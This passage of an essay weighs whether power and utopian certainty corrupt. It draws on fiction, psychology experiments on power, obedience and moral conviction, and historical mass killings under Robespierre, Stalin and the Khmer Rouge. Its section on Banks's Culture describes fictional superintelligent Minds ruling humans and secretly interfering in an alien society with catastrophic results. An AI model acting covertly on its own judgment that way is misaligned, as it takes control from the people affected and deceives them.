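In *Means, Ends, and the Critique of Pure Superheroes*, Loftis takes Dr Manhattan's reply as an objection to judging acts by their results, since the future is infinite and nobody can ever add up all the good and harm. That objection is too broad, because it would also stop us from saying that a vaccine had done any good. Rorschach's journal is a more specific problem for Veidt, whose peace depends on a lie that has to last. If the truth had only a 2% chance of coming out each year, it would be slightly more likely than not to come out within 35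 years.

If we ignore that risk, the case for Veidt's plan is strong when judged by expected deaths. Suppose he killed 3 million people and a nuclear war would have killed 3 billion. If his plan was sure to prevent the war and nothing less would have, it would save lives on average even if the chance of war was only a little over 0.1%. Loftis objects that it was unfair to sacrifice New Yorkers for everybody's peace, and adds the familiar utilitarian reply that keeping to a rule against killing does more good in the long run. Veidt could answer that this was the one time to break the rule. But he consulted nobody who might have known a less deadly way, and he murdered the people who helped him to keep them quiet.

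Critics are just as divided. Big Think's *'Watchmen' & the Necessity of Culling the Human Species* holds that Veidt's logic forces readers to side with him. Jeet Heer, whose objections appear in The Hooded Utilitarian's *Jeet Heer vs. The Watchmen*, finds him too much like a comic-book villain for the murders to seem real. Kristian Williams compares Veidt with the American president in the Cold War thriller *Fail-Safe*, who has New York bombed to prevent a war after an American attack accidentally destroys Moscow. In this comparison, as reported in The Hooded Utilitarian's *Watchmen vs Fail-Safe*, the president looks for alternatives and hesitates, while Veidt is perfectly confident. Veidt's anxious question to Dr Manhattan suggests that he has some doubts, though he asks it only after the killings.

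### Light Yagami and the people in his way

Light Yagami, the hero of the Japanese comic *Death Note* (2003–06), also has a secret to protect. He is a brilliant seventeen-year-old who finds a notebook that a god of death has dropped. If he writes down a person's name while picturing their face, that person dies. The writer, Tsugumi Ohba, gives him total power without an army or a party. Weber's greedy followers and Hayek's unscrupulous officials can't explain what goes wrong, because at first Light works alone in his bedroom.

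Light tries the notebook on a man holding children hostage, then on a thug attacking a woman. The two deaths horrify him. If he stopped, he would simply have killed two people, so he decides that he has begun something necessary. He plans to kill the world's criminals until only good people are left, and to rule them as a god. When the god of death remarks that Light would then be the only bad person left, Light doesn't understand what he means.

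The decisive scene in *Death Note* comes in the second chapter. A man appears on television, says that he is the famous detective L, and calls the unknown killer evil. Light is furious and kills him by writing his name in the notebook. The man, a condemned prisoner whom the real L has used as bait, has committed no crime that Light knows of. He has only disagreed with Light and promised to catch him. Light goes on to kill twelve FBI agents, and then the fiancée of one of them because she has worked out too much. He reasons that criminals will return if he is caught, so anyone who hunts him is helping criminals and may be killed. Once he believes that nobody else can save the world, he considers his own safety as important as the world's, and he can justify almost any murder that protects him.

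Halfway through Ohba's story, Light gives up the notebook as part of a scheme and loses all memory of it. He becomes a decent young man who works honestly with L and dislikes manipulating people. When he touches the notebook again, his memories return and he resumes killing. His character alone was evidently not enough to make him a murderer. It also took the notebook and his need to believe that his first killings were right.

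Light does get results, and near the end he claims that wars have stopped and crime has fallen by more than 70%. But his standards also rise. When a disciple announces that people who waste their talents will die too, Light objects only that it is too soon. After Light dies, the world quickly goes back to what it was. Ohba said in the series' official guidebook that he had no particular theme in mind.

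### Kiritsugu's ships

Kiritsugu Emiya, the hero of Gen Urobuchi's Japanese novel series *Fate/Zero* (2006–07), wants nothing for himself, so a reader can't blame his vanity, as they might with Light, who enjoys being a god. Kiritsugu is an assassin who always kills the few to save the many. He shot down a passenger plane with his mentor aboard because it was full of monsters that would have overrun a city. He hates killing by this rule, so he enters a deadly contest for the Holy Grail, which grants wishes, to ask for a world in which nobody has to follow it.

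He wins, and the Grail shows him how it would grant his wish. It asks him to imagine that the last 500 people alive are on two ships, 300 on one and 200 on the other. Both are sinking, and only he can repair them, one at a time. The 200 seize him and demand that he start with their ship, so he kills them and saves the 300. The survivors then divide between two new ships, 200 and 100, and the same thing happens. He has now killed 300 people to save 200, although he saved more than he killed each time. The table continues the pattern, keeping each split as close to three to two as whole numbers allow.

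| Choice | People alive before it | He saves | He kills | Killed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 500 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| 2nd | 300 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 3rd | 200 | 120 | 80 | 380 |
| 4th | 120 | 72 | 48 | 428 |
| 8th | 16 | 10 | 6 | 490 |
| 12th | 3 | 2 | 1 | 498 |

Each passenger has a better-than-even chance of surviving any single choice, but only a 0.4% chance of surviving all twelve. About 43 such choices would reduce eight billion people to two or three.

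Kiritsugu's rule leaves two survivors, which is better than if he had done nothing, because both ships would have sunk the first time and everyone would have died. The rule still fails because he applies it only to the choice in front of him and never asks why the ships keep sinking. Suppose that at the start he could have prevented all future leaks by sacrificing 240 people. Under his rule, he would kill 200 instead, because that is fewer. He would end up with 2 survivors instead of 260, failing by his own standard of saving as many people as possible.

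The Grail explains that it can make peace only by a method its owner knows, and Kiritsugu knows no method except killing. He rejects the wish and has the Grail destroyed, but its contents spill out and start a fire that kills hundreds of people. Urobuchi rigged the problem, since real emergencies seldom come in an endless series that only one man can deal with. He was also writing a prequel, so the fire had to happen. In an afterword, he admitted that he wanted to write heart-warming stories but that his plots always turned tragic.

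### What Banks had to change

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks preferred to imagine power used well. He set most of his science fiction, beginning with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), in or around the Culture, a civilisation of trillions of people spread across the galaxy. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run its ships and artificial worlds. They have more power over human beings than Sauron or the Party, and they use it to look after the Culture's people, who live for centuries with no money and almost no law. Most are happy.

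Banks set out the conditions for this in his 1994 essay *A Few Notes on the Culture*. Machines make everything anybody wants, so nobody has to give anything up for the common good. They also do the unpleasant work, so the Minds don't need to reward greedy followers or promote cruel officials. Banks thought life in space would make it hard for any central power to control people, because a ship or habitat can support itself and move away. He summed up the result as "socialism within, anarchy without". In the novels, whole factions leave when they disagree with a war, and the other Minds let them go. The Culture also punishes murder mildly. People stop inviting the murderer to parties, and a small machine follows him everywhere to make sure he doesn't kill again.

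With that much abundance and freedom to leave, a ruler has little reason to coerce anyone. But Banks also had to assume that the Minds are good. They could read everyone's thoughts, and they refrain because other Minds would shun one that did. If most Minds decided to start, the human citizens could not stop them. Banks says little about how the Culture's founders built this society while avoiding the dangers that ruined Rubashov's revolution. The novels therefore make it easier to believe that great power and a good society can exist together, but a reformer on Earth can learn little from them about how to bring that about.

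The Culture does most of its harm to outsiders, who don't live under these conditions. In *Look to Windward* (2000), its agents secretly interfere in the politics of the Chelgrians, an alien people with a cruel caste system, to bring an egalitarian leader to power. They expect peaceful reform, but the lower castes take revenge on their old masters, and billions die in the civil war. The Culture admits its part and apologises, but it had never told the Chelgrians what it was doing, and they couldn't move to another world to avoid the consequences.

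## Do experiments show that power and moral certainty corrupt?

The British historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely". Records of corrupt rulers can't settle whether he was right, because corrupt people may be more likely to seek power. Psychologists avoid this problem by assigning power at random, usually by giving students control over small sums of money. In other experiments, they study people who feel morally certain, or who believe they are hurting someone for a good cause.

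### Leaders who divide money

For *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and randomly chose 162 as leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how many points to give himself and his followers, who were sitting in the same room. By default, he received 220 points and each follower received 190. He could give up 10 points to make everyone's payout equal, or take 50 extra points and reduce his followers' combined payout by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option: to take 150 extra points and reduce their followers' combined payout by 180. The researchers counted a leader as more powerful if he had three followers instead of one, or four options instead of three.

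Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, repeated the game with 149 leaders at another European university. The table shows how many leaders took extra points in each experiment. The Swiss figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the others come directly from the counts.

| Leader's power | Swiss experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
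| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Adding the fourth option made leaders more selfish both times, but having more followers did so only in Switzerland. Giurge and colleagues had left out 14 leaders whose sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity, and when they included them, the effect of the fourth option was no longer statistically significant.

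The design also leaves room for a milder explanation than corruption. A leader with one follower gains 50 points by making that person lose 60. With three followers, each loses only 20, so he may think he is doing less harm. The fourth option triples what he can gain. If taking the points would bother his conscience as much as losing 100 points, he will turn down 50 but accept 150, without any change in his conscience.

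### Whether power changes people or reveals them

In their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues followed 168 leaders through three stages of five rounds each. They first asked everyone what a responsible leader would do, and only 3% approved of taking extra points. All the leaders started with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 of them, chosen at random, got two more followers, and in the third they also got the most selfish option. Their estimated chance of taking extra points in every round of a stage rose from 20% in the first stage to 25% in the second and 39% in the third. Among leaders whose power didn't change, it stayed between 13% and 15%.

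Most of these leaders had said that taking extra was irresponsible. In the last ten rounds, 47% of those with little power lived up to this, compared with 19% of those with more. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty took less at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty kept them from taking more as their power grew. The increase in taking was largest among leaders with high testosterone.

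Power therefore made the same people behave worse, but it is still unclear whether their values changed, because the temptation grew with the power. Finding out would have required a fourth stage in which the Swiss students lost their power again. Light Yagami becomes decent when he loses his notebook and his memories of it, and some of the students might have recovered just as quickly.

Giurge and colleagues have better evidence of a change in the person. Before choosing a payment, the leaders in their experiment considered three unrelated moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a fatal overdose to a patient in pain. Leaders with three followers gave less weight to principles such as justice than leaders with one follower did, scoring about 7 points lower on a scale where the average was 39. Yet they took no more money, so power over more people may have affected their moral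 reasoning but not their behavior.

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles et al., 2012) found that the effect of power depends on a person's moral identity, which is how central being fair, kind and honest is to his view of himself. In a survey of working adults, those with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, and those with a strong one acted less selfishly. In a laboratory experiment, students could each take up to ten points from a shared pot. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among students who had written about having power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5.

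The writing task is a weakness, because people who have just described being powerful may guess how the experimenter expects them to behave. No large direct replication has followed, but other experiments have had similar results. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017) describes a Dutch study in which students took tokens from a common pool. Being called the leader made competitive students take more, because they felt entitled to it, but made no difference to cooperative students. The article concludes that nice people don't suddenly become tyrants, which is too reassuring given how many of the Swiss leaders broke their own rule.

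Two recent reviews combine hundreds of these studies. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) covers 269,534 participants and finds that power makes people bolder, mostly by changing how they feel. Its lead author, Tyler Sabey, says in W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) that "power is like caffeine", because it strengthens whatever would normally be there. Powerful people are more likely to help and speak up, and also to be aggressive and take risks.

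*Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024) combined 154 studies to measure how strongly power is related to behaviour. Power had a correlation of 0.21 with useful initiative, such as speaking up and innovating, and 0.19 with competitive, dishonest, aggressive or self-serving behaviour. The second correlation means that power accounts for less than 4% of the variation in such behaviour. Unlike Sabey, Wei and Jiao found that powerful people were, if anything, slightly less helpful.

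The experiments give some support to the idea that power reveals character and some to the idea that it changes people. If power mainly revealed character, a country could protect itself by choosing its leaders well. Because power may also change them, a cautious country would also limit what they can do and for how long.

### People who are sure they are right

A ruler who wants no money for himself could pass all these tests and still be dangerous. The anti-utopian argument is about people who are certain of their cause, and power may make them more certain. Wiltermuth and Flynn (2013) argue in *Power, Moral Clarity, and Punishment in the Workplace* that people who feel powerful see less ambiguity in questions of right and wrong, and therefore punish wrongdoers more harshly. In one of their experiments, people who recalled having power judged others' misconduct with more confidence than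 people who recalled lacking it.

The American psychologist Linda Skitka studies moral convictions, which are attitudes based on beliefs about right and wrong. She and Houston (2001) asked people to judge the case of a man accused of murder. In one version the state executes him after a full trial, and in another a vigilante kills him before the trial. When participants knew he was guilty, they thought his death was about equally fair either way. The trial mattered to them only when they were unsure of his guilt.

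The researchers had already told readers who was guilty, which is largely what a trial is meant to find out, so the readers' response doesn't necessarily show contempt for the law. Real vigilantes and revolutionaries are often just as certain without reliable information. The experiment therefore shows how certainty can make fair procedures seem unnecessary, but it doesn't show that people with strong convictions become certain too easily.

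Skitka and Mullen (2002) found a similar pattern in a real case. They surveyed Americans before and after federal agents seized Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy, from relatives in Miami to return him to his father. People with strong moral views about where he belonged judged the fairness of the procedure largely by whether they liked the result. But Napier and Tyler (2008) re-examined evidence of this kind and found that people with moral convictions still cared about fair treatment, so conviction seems to weaken that concern without removing it.

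Later researchers connected conviction with violence. Mooijman and colleagues (2018) found that during the 2015 protests in Baltimore, arrests rose with the number of tweets that discussed the protests in moral terms. In follow-up experiments, people who saw a protest as a moral issue were more accepting of violence at it, mainly when they thought others shared their view. Workman, Yoder and Decety (2020) showed photographs of violent protests to about thirty people in a brain scanner, and those with stronger convictions were more supportive of violence for causes they agreed with. The arrests are a sign of real violence, but their correlation with the tweets doesn't establish that moral language caused it. The follow-up experiments and the brain-scan study measured only approval of violence, which participants could express without risk.

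Moral conviction can also protect potential victims. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) put people who opposed torture into a discussion where everyone else seemed to support it. Those with the strongest moral convictions were the least likely to give way. A country of people without convictions would be easy to lead into atrocities, so warning people against moral certainty can't be enough. It also matters whether people are certain about a limit on what they may do to others or about a goal that others must help them reach.

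### Hurting someone for science

In the early 1960s the American psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University that they were helping with research on learning. They had to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer, raising the voltage every time. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers went up to 450 volts. Milgram thought they had stopped feeling responsible and were just carrying out the experimenter's wishes.

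The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think Milgram's volunteers continued because they believed in the research. They note that the experimenter's bluntest order, that the volunteer had no choice and must go on, worked very badly. In 2014 they and Megan Birney tested this idea with a harmless task in place of the shocks, choosing nasty words to describe increasingly likeable groups. Participants kept going longer when the researchers said that the experiment required it than when they gave a direct order. Milgram's own results offer some support. When he moved the study from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, full obedience fell to 19 of 40, perhaps because the research seemed less important.

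Another possible reading of Milgram's results is that some volunteers obeyed because they didn't think they were hurting anyone. Hollander and Turowetz (2017) listened to recordings of interviews that Milgram's team conducted right after the sessions. Obedient volunteers more often said that they hadn't thought the man was being harmed than that they had wanted to help science. Perry and colleagues (2020) found in Milgram's archive that people who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop.

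The obedience finding has replicated reasonably well. In Burger's 2009 version, which stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons, 70% of participants were ready to continue. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people followed harmful orders from a woman as readily as from a man. Neither result shows why people obey.

Haslam and Reicher found a closer match to the anti-utopian argument in the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners. Textbooks long presented it as proof that the role of guard makes people cruel. In 2019 Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel analysed a recording in which the student acting as warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher on the prisoners. The warden justifies this by saying that the results will help to reform real prisons.

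### Good deeds as permission

Someone who has made sacrifices for a cause might also feel he has earned the right to behave badly. Psychologists call this moral licensing. In the original experiments, Monin and Miller (2001) gave some students a chance to reject sexist statements. Those students were then more willing to say that a particular job would suit a man better.

As more studies have been done, estimates of how much worse people behave after doing good have shrunk. Blanken and colleagues (2014) failed in three attempts to reproduce a well-known experiment in which people who had written about their own good qualities gave less to charity. Rotella and colleagues (2025) combined 111 experiments with 19,335 participants and found a small average effect of 0.18 standard deviations. The effect was 0.61 when somebody had watched the good deed and 0.14 when nobody had. An effect of 0.14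 means that a person who has just done something good will behave worse than a person who hasn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Doing good in private therefore gives people little or no licence to behave badly afterwards. The effect is larger when people are observed, which suggests that a good deed mainly earns credit with others. That may still matter in politics, because a liberation hero can expect the public to excuse things it would condemn in a stranger.

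### Imagining a perfect society

Few psychologists have studied utopian thinking itself. Fernando and colleagues (2018) found that people asked to describe their ideal society were less satisfied with society as it is, and more willing to take part in civic life, than people who had not done so. People became more engaged if they imagined the ideal first and then compared it with reality, but not if they began with reality.

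The effect also depended on the kind of society people imagined. In later work by the same group, people who thought about a green society, in which everyone shares resources and looks after nature, became more willing to get involved. People who thought about a high-tech society of limitless wealth did not. These are stated intentions, and people who say they will volunteer may not do it. Still, the results count against the idea that imagining a perfect society is harmful in itself.

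None of these experiments measured whether people would force anyone to live in their ideal society. The closest measures of coercion come from games about money. In Hoeft and Mill's *Abuse of Power* (2024), players can pay into a fund that benefits everyone, and only one player can punish the others. Punishers often used this power for personal gain, however strong it was and whatever players could see of each other's payments. *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse* (2025) studied similar groups. People generally agreed that a punisher shouldn't pay in too little while making others pay more. But players who happened to have such a punisher thought this less wrong than players who didn't, which suggests that people may get used to being coerced.

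A direct test would combine the two kinds of experiment. Researchers could ask half the punishers to end cheating in their group completely and the other half to reduce it, and pay them all the same fixed sum to rule out greed as a motive. If the first half fined people more heavily for the same offences, and kept doing so after the fines had stopped working, that would be good evidence that pursuing a perfect goal makes people more coercive.

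### From a game to a country

Even that experiment would be very different from government. A leader in the first Swiss game played for about fifteen minutes and earned at most $21. He had no rivals, and no followers of the kind Weber described, who want loot or revenge. Nobody lied to him about the results of his decisions. He got his power by chance, whereas a ruler has usually spent years pursuing it and may have had to be ruthless to succeed.

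Rulers differ from the people in these experiments in ways that could make them more or less corruptible. A ruler has more time to become corrupt and more people to flatter him, but courts, newspapers and concern for his place in history may restrain him. Most of the research is about people who *feel* powerful, and in Wei and Jiao's review that feeling predicted behaviour much better than their actual position did. Some of the most murderous rulers have had enormous power and felt constantly under threat, so they may resemble neither group in a typical experiment.

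Experiments are also bad at detecting rare disasters. Suppose one person in a hundred would become a mass murderer if he had complete power. In the second Swiss experiment, 72 leaders gained power, and there is a 48% chance that a group of that size would include no such person. If it did include one, he could do nothing worse than take 150 extra points, and the results would not distinguish him from the other leaders who took them.

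## Have utopian aims caused mass killing?

Anyone who claims that utopians commit the worst abuses has to look at history, because experiments can't show what people would do with a whole state under their control. A mass killing is a large, coordinated campaign of lethal violence that systematically targets civilians. *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022) reports estimates that such campaigns have killed between 80 and 200 million people since 1900. By comparison, about 34 million soldiers died in battle in the twentieth century. Critics of utopian politics often point to revolutionary France, Stalin's Soviet Union, and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge.

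### Robespierre and the Terror

On 30 May 1791 the lawyer Maximilien Robespierre asked the French assembly to abolish the death penalty. He argued that judges make mistakes, and that a society which kills a prisoner it has disarmed is like a grown man who slaughters a child. The assembly kept the penalty. In December 1792 he demanded the death of the deposed king, Louis XVI, without a trial. He said that he still hated capital punishment, but that Louis had to die so that the country could live.

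By February 1794 Robespierre was the best-known member of the Committee of Public Safety, which ran the government while France fought most of its neighbours and several revolts at home. In a speech that month he described the goal as the peaceful enjoyment of liberty and equality. He said that a popular government needed both virtue and terror during a revolution, and he called terror "an emanation of virtue" because, in his view, it was only swift and inflexible justice. In June a new law denied defendants lawyers and made death the only penalty. Over the next seven weeks the Paris tribunal sent about 1,400 people to the guillotine, more than in the previous fourteen months. Robespierre's colleagues, many of whom feared they would be next, had him executed on 28 July.

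French courts passed about 17,000 death sentences during the Terror. The total is perhaps 40,000 with the people who were shot without trial or left to die in prison, and the civil war in the Vendée, in western France, killed many more. The American historian Donald Greer, who counted the sentences in 1935, found that about seven in ten came from the regions of armed revolt, which suggests that the government was fighting for survival. The French historian François Furet put more weight on ideology and pointed out that executions in Paris peaked when French armies were winning. Historians also disagree about how much Robespierre controlled, since he rarely attended the Committee of Public Safety in his last month.

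### Stalin's Great Terror

Stalin announced in November 1936 that the Soviet Union had largely achieved socialism and no longer had any exploiting classes. A few months later he told the party's leaders that the remnants of those classes would fight more desperately the more the country succeeded, which made every success a reason to expect more sabotage.

The Moscow trials of old Bolsheviks had already begun when Stalin purged the army's high command and turned on the wider population in the summer of 1937. A secret order of 30 July directed the police to end "once and for all" the subversion by former kulaks (richer peasants), criminals and other "anti-Soviet elements". Its regional quotas totalled about 76,000 people to shoot and 193,000 to send to camps. Regional officials asked for higher quotas and usually got them. Further orders targeted Poles, Germans and other minorities with ties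 abroad. Stalin ended the campaign in November 1938.

Soviet police recorded about 682,000 executions in 1937 and 1938, and estimates that include deaths in custody run to about 1.2 million. The British historian Robert Conquest saw the terror as Stalin's plan to destroy every possible rival. J. Arch Getty, an American, gives more weight to anxious regional party bosses who pressed for mass arrests. The Russian historian Oleg Khlevniuk thinks Stalin was removing potential traitors before a war he expected. If so, the purge badly undermined its own purpose because, as Leader Maynard points out, it left the Red Army desperately weak when Germany invaded in 1941.

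### The Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's communist movement, won a civil war in April 1975 and set out to create a self-sufficient society of collective farms. According to an essay on the site E-International Relations, they emptied the capital, Phnom Penh, and forced about two million townspeople into the countryside. They shut universities, hospitals and markets, took over private property, broke up families and subjected people to forced labour. Their leader, Pol Pot, warned of "ugly microbes" rotting the country from within. The victims included Vietnamese, Chinese and Cham Muslim minorities, and later many of the party's own officials. A Vietnamese invasion ended the regime in January 1979.

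At least 1.5 million of Cambodia's roughly eight million people died under the Khmer Rouge. Local officials and soldiers killed at least half of them, and most of the others died of hunger, disease and overwork. The historian Ben Kiernan attributes the killing to the regime's racism and its drive for total power. The essay argues instead that ideology made the killing permissible but did not trigger it, and cites interviews with 58 former low-level members of the Khmer Rouge. They sometimes repeated the party's slogans, but when asked why they had killed, they talked more about fear for their families, revenge on old enemies and hope of promotion.

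These interviews are weak evidence of what the killers believed, because a former killer has good reason to say he was afraid. They also don't show why the leaders gave the orders. Vietnam under Ho Chi Minh offers a better argument against blaming ideology alone, because it was also communist but had no killing on Cambodia's scale.

### The case for blaming utopia

The American historian Eric Weitz made the fullest modern case that utopian visions lead to mass killing in *A Century of Genocide: Utopias of Race and Nation* (2003). He compared the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, Cambodia and Bosnia. In each, he argued, leaders promised a harmonious future and divided the population into people who belonged in it and people who did not. War or revolution then gave them the chance to remove the second group.

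Leader Maynard traces this approach to Popper, Berlin and Arendt. Popper and Berlin argued that a perfect end seems to justify any means. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Arendt argued that totalitarian terror grows worse after the regime has beaten its opponents, when an ordinary tyrant could relax. Totalitarian leaders believe that they are carrying out a law of history or nature, under which there will always be somebody to condemn.

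Her claim fits Stalin well, since he had defeated all organised opposition years before 1937. It also fits the last weeks of the Terror in Paris, but not the much larger number of executions in the rebel regions.

### Ordinary ideas about security

Leader Maynard, a political scientist at King's College London, thinks writers in this tradition blame the wrong ideas. Nearly every society believes it may defend itself against enemies, punish serious criminals and honour soldiers who carry out hard duties. In his view, mass killing becomes possible when leaders stretch these beliefs to justify killing unarmed civilians. He calls the result "ideologically radicalised security politics", and the people who promote it security hardliners.

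Leader Maynard studies four campaigns in detail: Stalinist repression (1930–1938), the Allied bombing of Germany and Japan (1940–1945), the massacres in Guatemala's civil war (1978–1983) and the Rwandan genocide (1994). The dates come from New Books Network's summary of the book. Only Stalin's government was trying to build a new kind of society. The British and Americans wanted to win a war, Guatemala's army wanted to crush left-wing guerrillas, and Rwanda's leaders wanted to keep power while a rebel army advanced. Yet Leader Maynard finds the same six clusters of hardline ideas behind mass killing in general. Several of the examples below come from *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Leader Maynard, 2014).

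| Hardline idea | Example |
|---|---|
| The civilians are a threat | Rwanda's army warned of Tutsi "inside or outside the country" who wanted to reconquer power |
| They are guilty of serious crimes | A German policeman who took part in mass shootings had believed that all Jews were criminals |
| They have no common identity with "us" | Supporters of the 2017 attacks on Myanmar's Rohingya minority called them "Bengalis" |
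| Killing them is dutiful, tough and soldierly | A speaker told Bolsheviks to throw their "bourgeois humanitarianism" out of the window |
| Killing them will bring great strategic benefits | The head of Britain's bomber force predicted in December 1943 that bombing could make Germany surrender by April |
| There is no real alternative | Hitler's secretary Martin Bormann said that the struggle for existence goes on "whether we like it or not" |

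The Ottoman Empire's destruction of its Armenian population shows why Leader Maynard thinks these ideas matter as much as the situation does. In 1915 Ottoman leaders were at war with Russia and feared that Armenian nationalists would side with it. But most Armenians did not, the government had milder ways to protect itself, and other European empires with similar worries about minorities did not try to annihilate them. The war alone can't explain the genocide, because the leaders also had to believe that a whole people was the enemy.

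### People who kill without believing

Leader Maynard also criticises what he calls the "true believer" model, in which ideology leads to violence only through people deeply committed to an ideal society. Both sides of the older debate relied on this model. One emphasised the fanatics, while the other found few of them among the killers and concluded that ideology hardly mattered.

He objects first that people can act on ideas they hold only loosely. A village official in Myanmar who said that Muslims were violent and unwelcome admitted he had never met one, and thanked Facebook for the information. Second, an ideology can influence what people do even if they don't believe it, once it shapes the rules and rewards of the organisations they belong to. The Khmer Rouge interviews illustrate this. A man who killed because he feared a charge of treason may have had no interest in communism, but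 the party's ideas determined who counted as a traitor and what he had to do to avoid the charge.

This improves on counting fanatics, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because Leader Maynard can explain a sincere killer, a half-hearted one and a cynical one equally well. He also defines ideology broadly, as any distinctive political worldview. Almost any leader who orders a massacre will call the victims dangerous, so finding such talk during the killing proves little. The theory needs evidence that the hardline ideas were influential beforehand, and that similar governments without them did not commit mass killings.

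His cases of Guatemala, Rwanda and the Allied bombing show that leaders can organise mass killing without any plan for a perfect society, but they are only weak evidence that such a plan made no difference where there was one.

### Killing as a strategy

In *Final Solutions* (2004), the American political scientist Benjamin Valentino argued that a small group of leaders usually chooses mass killing as a means to achieve their most important goals or counter what they "see as their most dangerous threats", after other policies have failed or seemed too demanding. In guerrilla wars, for example, an army that can't find the fighters may attack the villages that feed them. He thought leaders need little public enthusiasm for mass killing to carry it out.

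Valentino still gave ideology a role. He noticed that most communist governments have never carried out mass killings, and that the ones that did were trying to take land and property from huge numbers of people very quickly. Those people resisted, or the leaders expected them to. On this account, a utopian goal can lead to mass killing through the practical difficulty of dispossessing millions of people against their will.

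The guerrilla-war explanation fits Cambodia poorly, because the Khmer Rouge had already won. In *Genocidal Consolidation*, Van der Maat finds that in roughly 40% of episodes of mass violence, the government attacked people in areas it firmly controlled. He attributes this to rivalry within the leadership. A leader who can't safely move against a powerful colleague may start a campaign of killing that forces everyone to take sides. This would help explain why the Khmer Rouge purged its own officials during the massacres.

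Ordinary threats to a government are enough to start mass killing. *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (Perkoski and Chenoweth 2018) found that governments deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians in just under half of all uprisings that aimed to overthrow a government or break away from it. Political institutions also affect the risk. *From Repression to Genocide* (Gates and Aydin 2008) reports that limits on executive power do a lot to prevent mass killing, whereas mass political participation on its own makes governments more likely to target civilians.

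But a strategy helps a leader only if he is right about its results. Leader Maynard notes that the Guatemalan army's massacres of Maya villagers drove many survivors to join the guerrillas. Anyone who explains such a massacre as a strategy has to say why the leaders expected it to work, and their beliefs about the enemy will be a large part of the answer.

### What the statistics show

Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. She wanted to know what distinguished the 35 that led to genocide or to "politicide", her word for the mass murder of political opponents. One of her six risk factors was a ruling elite with an "exclusionary ideology", a belief system with an overriding purpose that justifies persecuting or eliminating certain kinds of people.

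In her model, an exclusionary ideology multiplied the odds of genocide or politicide by 2.55. A country in crisis had a 2.8% chance with none of the six risk factors and a 6.9% chance with only an exclusionary ideology. Autocracy raised the chance to 9%, and all six factors together raised it to 90%.

Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, found a mistake in the timing of Harff's data. Where a genocide had happened, she had used data from the year before it. Where none had, she had mostly used data from around the start of the crisis. Hazlett used the year before the crisis began in every case. Two of the six factors, earlier genocides and rule by an ethnic minority, then stopped being useful predictors, but ideology became a stronger one. Ideology also mattered in his fuller model, which includes war and military strength. There it multiplies the odds of genocide by about 55, which is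 hard to believe and probably comes from fitting nine variables to 33 genocides.

Kim's *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (2016) came closer to testing the effect of utopian politics. It compared revolutionary leaders, defined as those who had taken power in a revolution and radically changed their society's institutions, with all other leaders in 162 countries from 1955 to 2004. Revolutionary leaders accounted for 13% of the years studied but began 18 of the 41 genocides and politicides.

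| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harff | Exclusionary ideology or none, 126 crises | Odds 2.55 times as high (p = 0.07) |
| Hazlett | The same, 124 crises with the timing corrected | Odds about 3.7 times as high (p = 0.02) |
| Kim | Revolutionary leaders or others, allowing for war, wealth and instability | Yearly risk 1.3% instead of 0.3% |
| Kim | Revolutionary leaders *with* an exclusionary ideology, or leaders who took office by regular means | Odds about 7.5 times as high (p < 0.01) |
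| Kim | Revolutionary leaders *without* one, or leaders who took office by regular means | Odds about 1.8 times as high (not statistically significant) |

If the yearly risk stayed at 1.3%, a revolutionary leader who ruled for ten years would have about a 12% chance of starting a mass killing, compared with 3% for a non-revolutionary leader. Most revolutionary leaders would therefore never start one, though their average risk would be about four times that of other leaders.

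None of this measures utopianism itself. Harff counted strict Marxist-Leninists as exclusionary, but also South Africa's apartheid government, anticommunist military regimes in Latin America, and secular nationalists in Turkey and Egypt. Few of these promised a perfect society. Kim used the same classification, so the result in the fourth row may reflect a willingness to exclude people rather than a wish to transform society. The last row supports that reading, since revolutionaries who wanted radical change without an exclusionary ideology were not clearly more dangerous than ordinary leaders. Kim adds that revolutionaries differ from other leaders in their experience of violence, appetite for risk and command of loyal organisations, and that the data can't separate the effects of these differences from the effects of their ideas.

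### How a utopian goal creates enemies

Weitz and Leader Maynard may both be right if utopian goals make ordinary opponents look like mortal threats. A government that abolishes private farming gives millions of peaceful farmers a reason to resist it. It may also blame a poor harvest on sabotage, like the official who was too sure of his factory's design. Revolutionaries may believe that their defeat would end humanity's one chance of a just society, whereas an ordinary government that loses power can hope to win it back.

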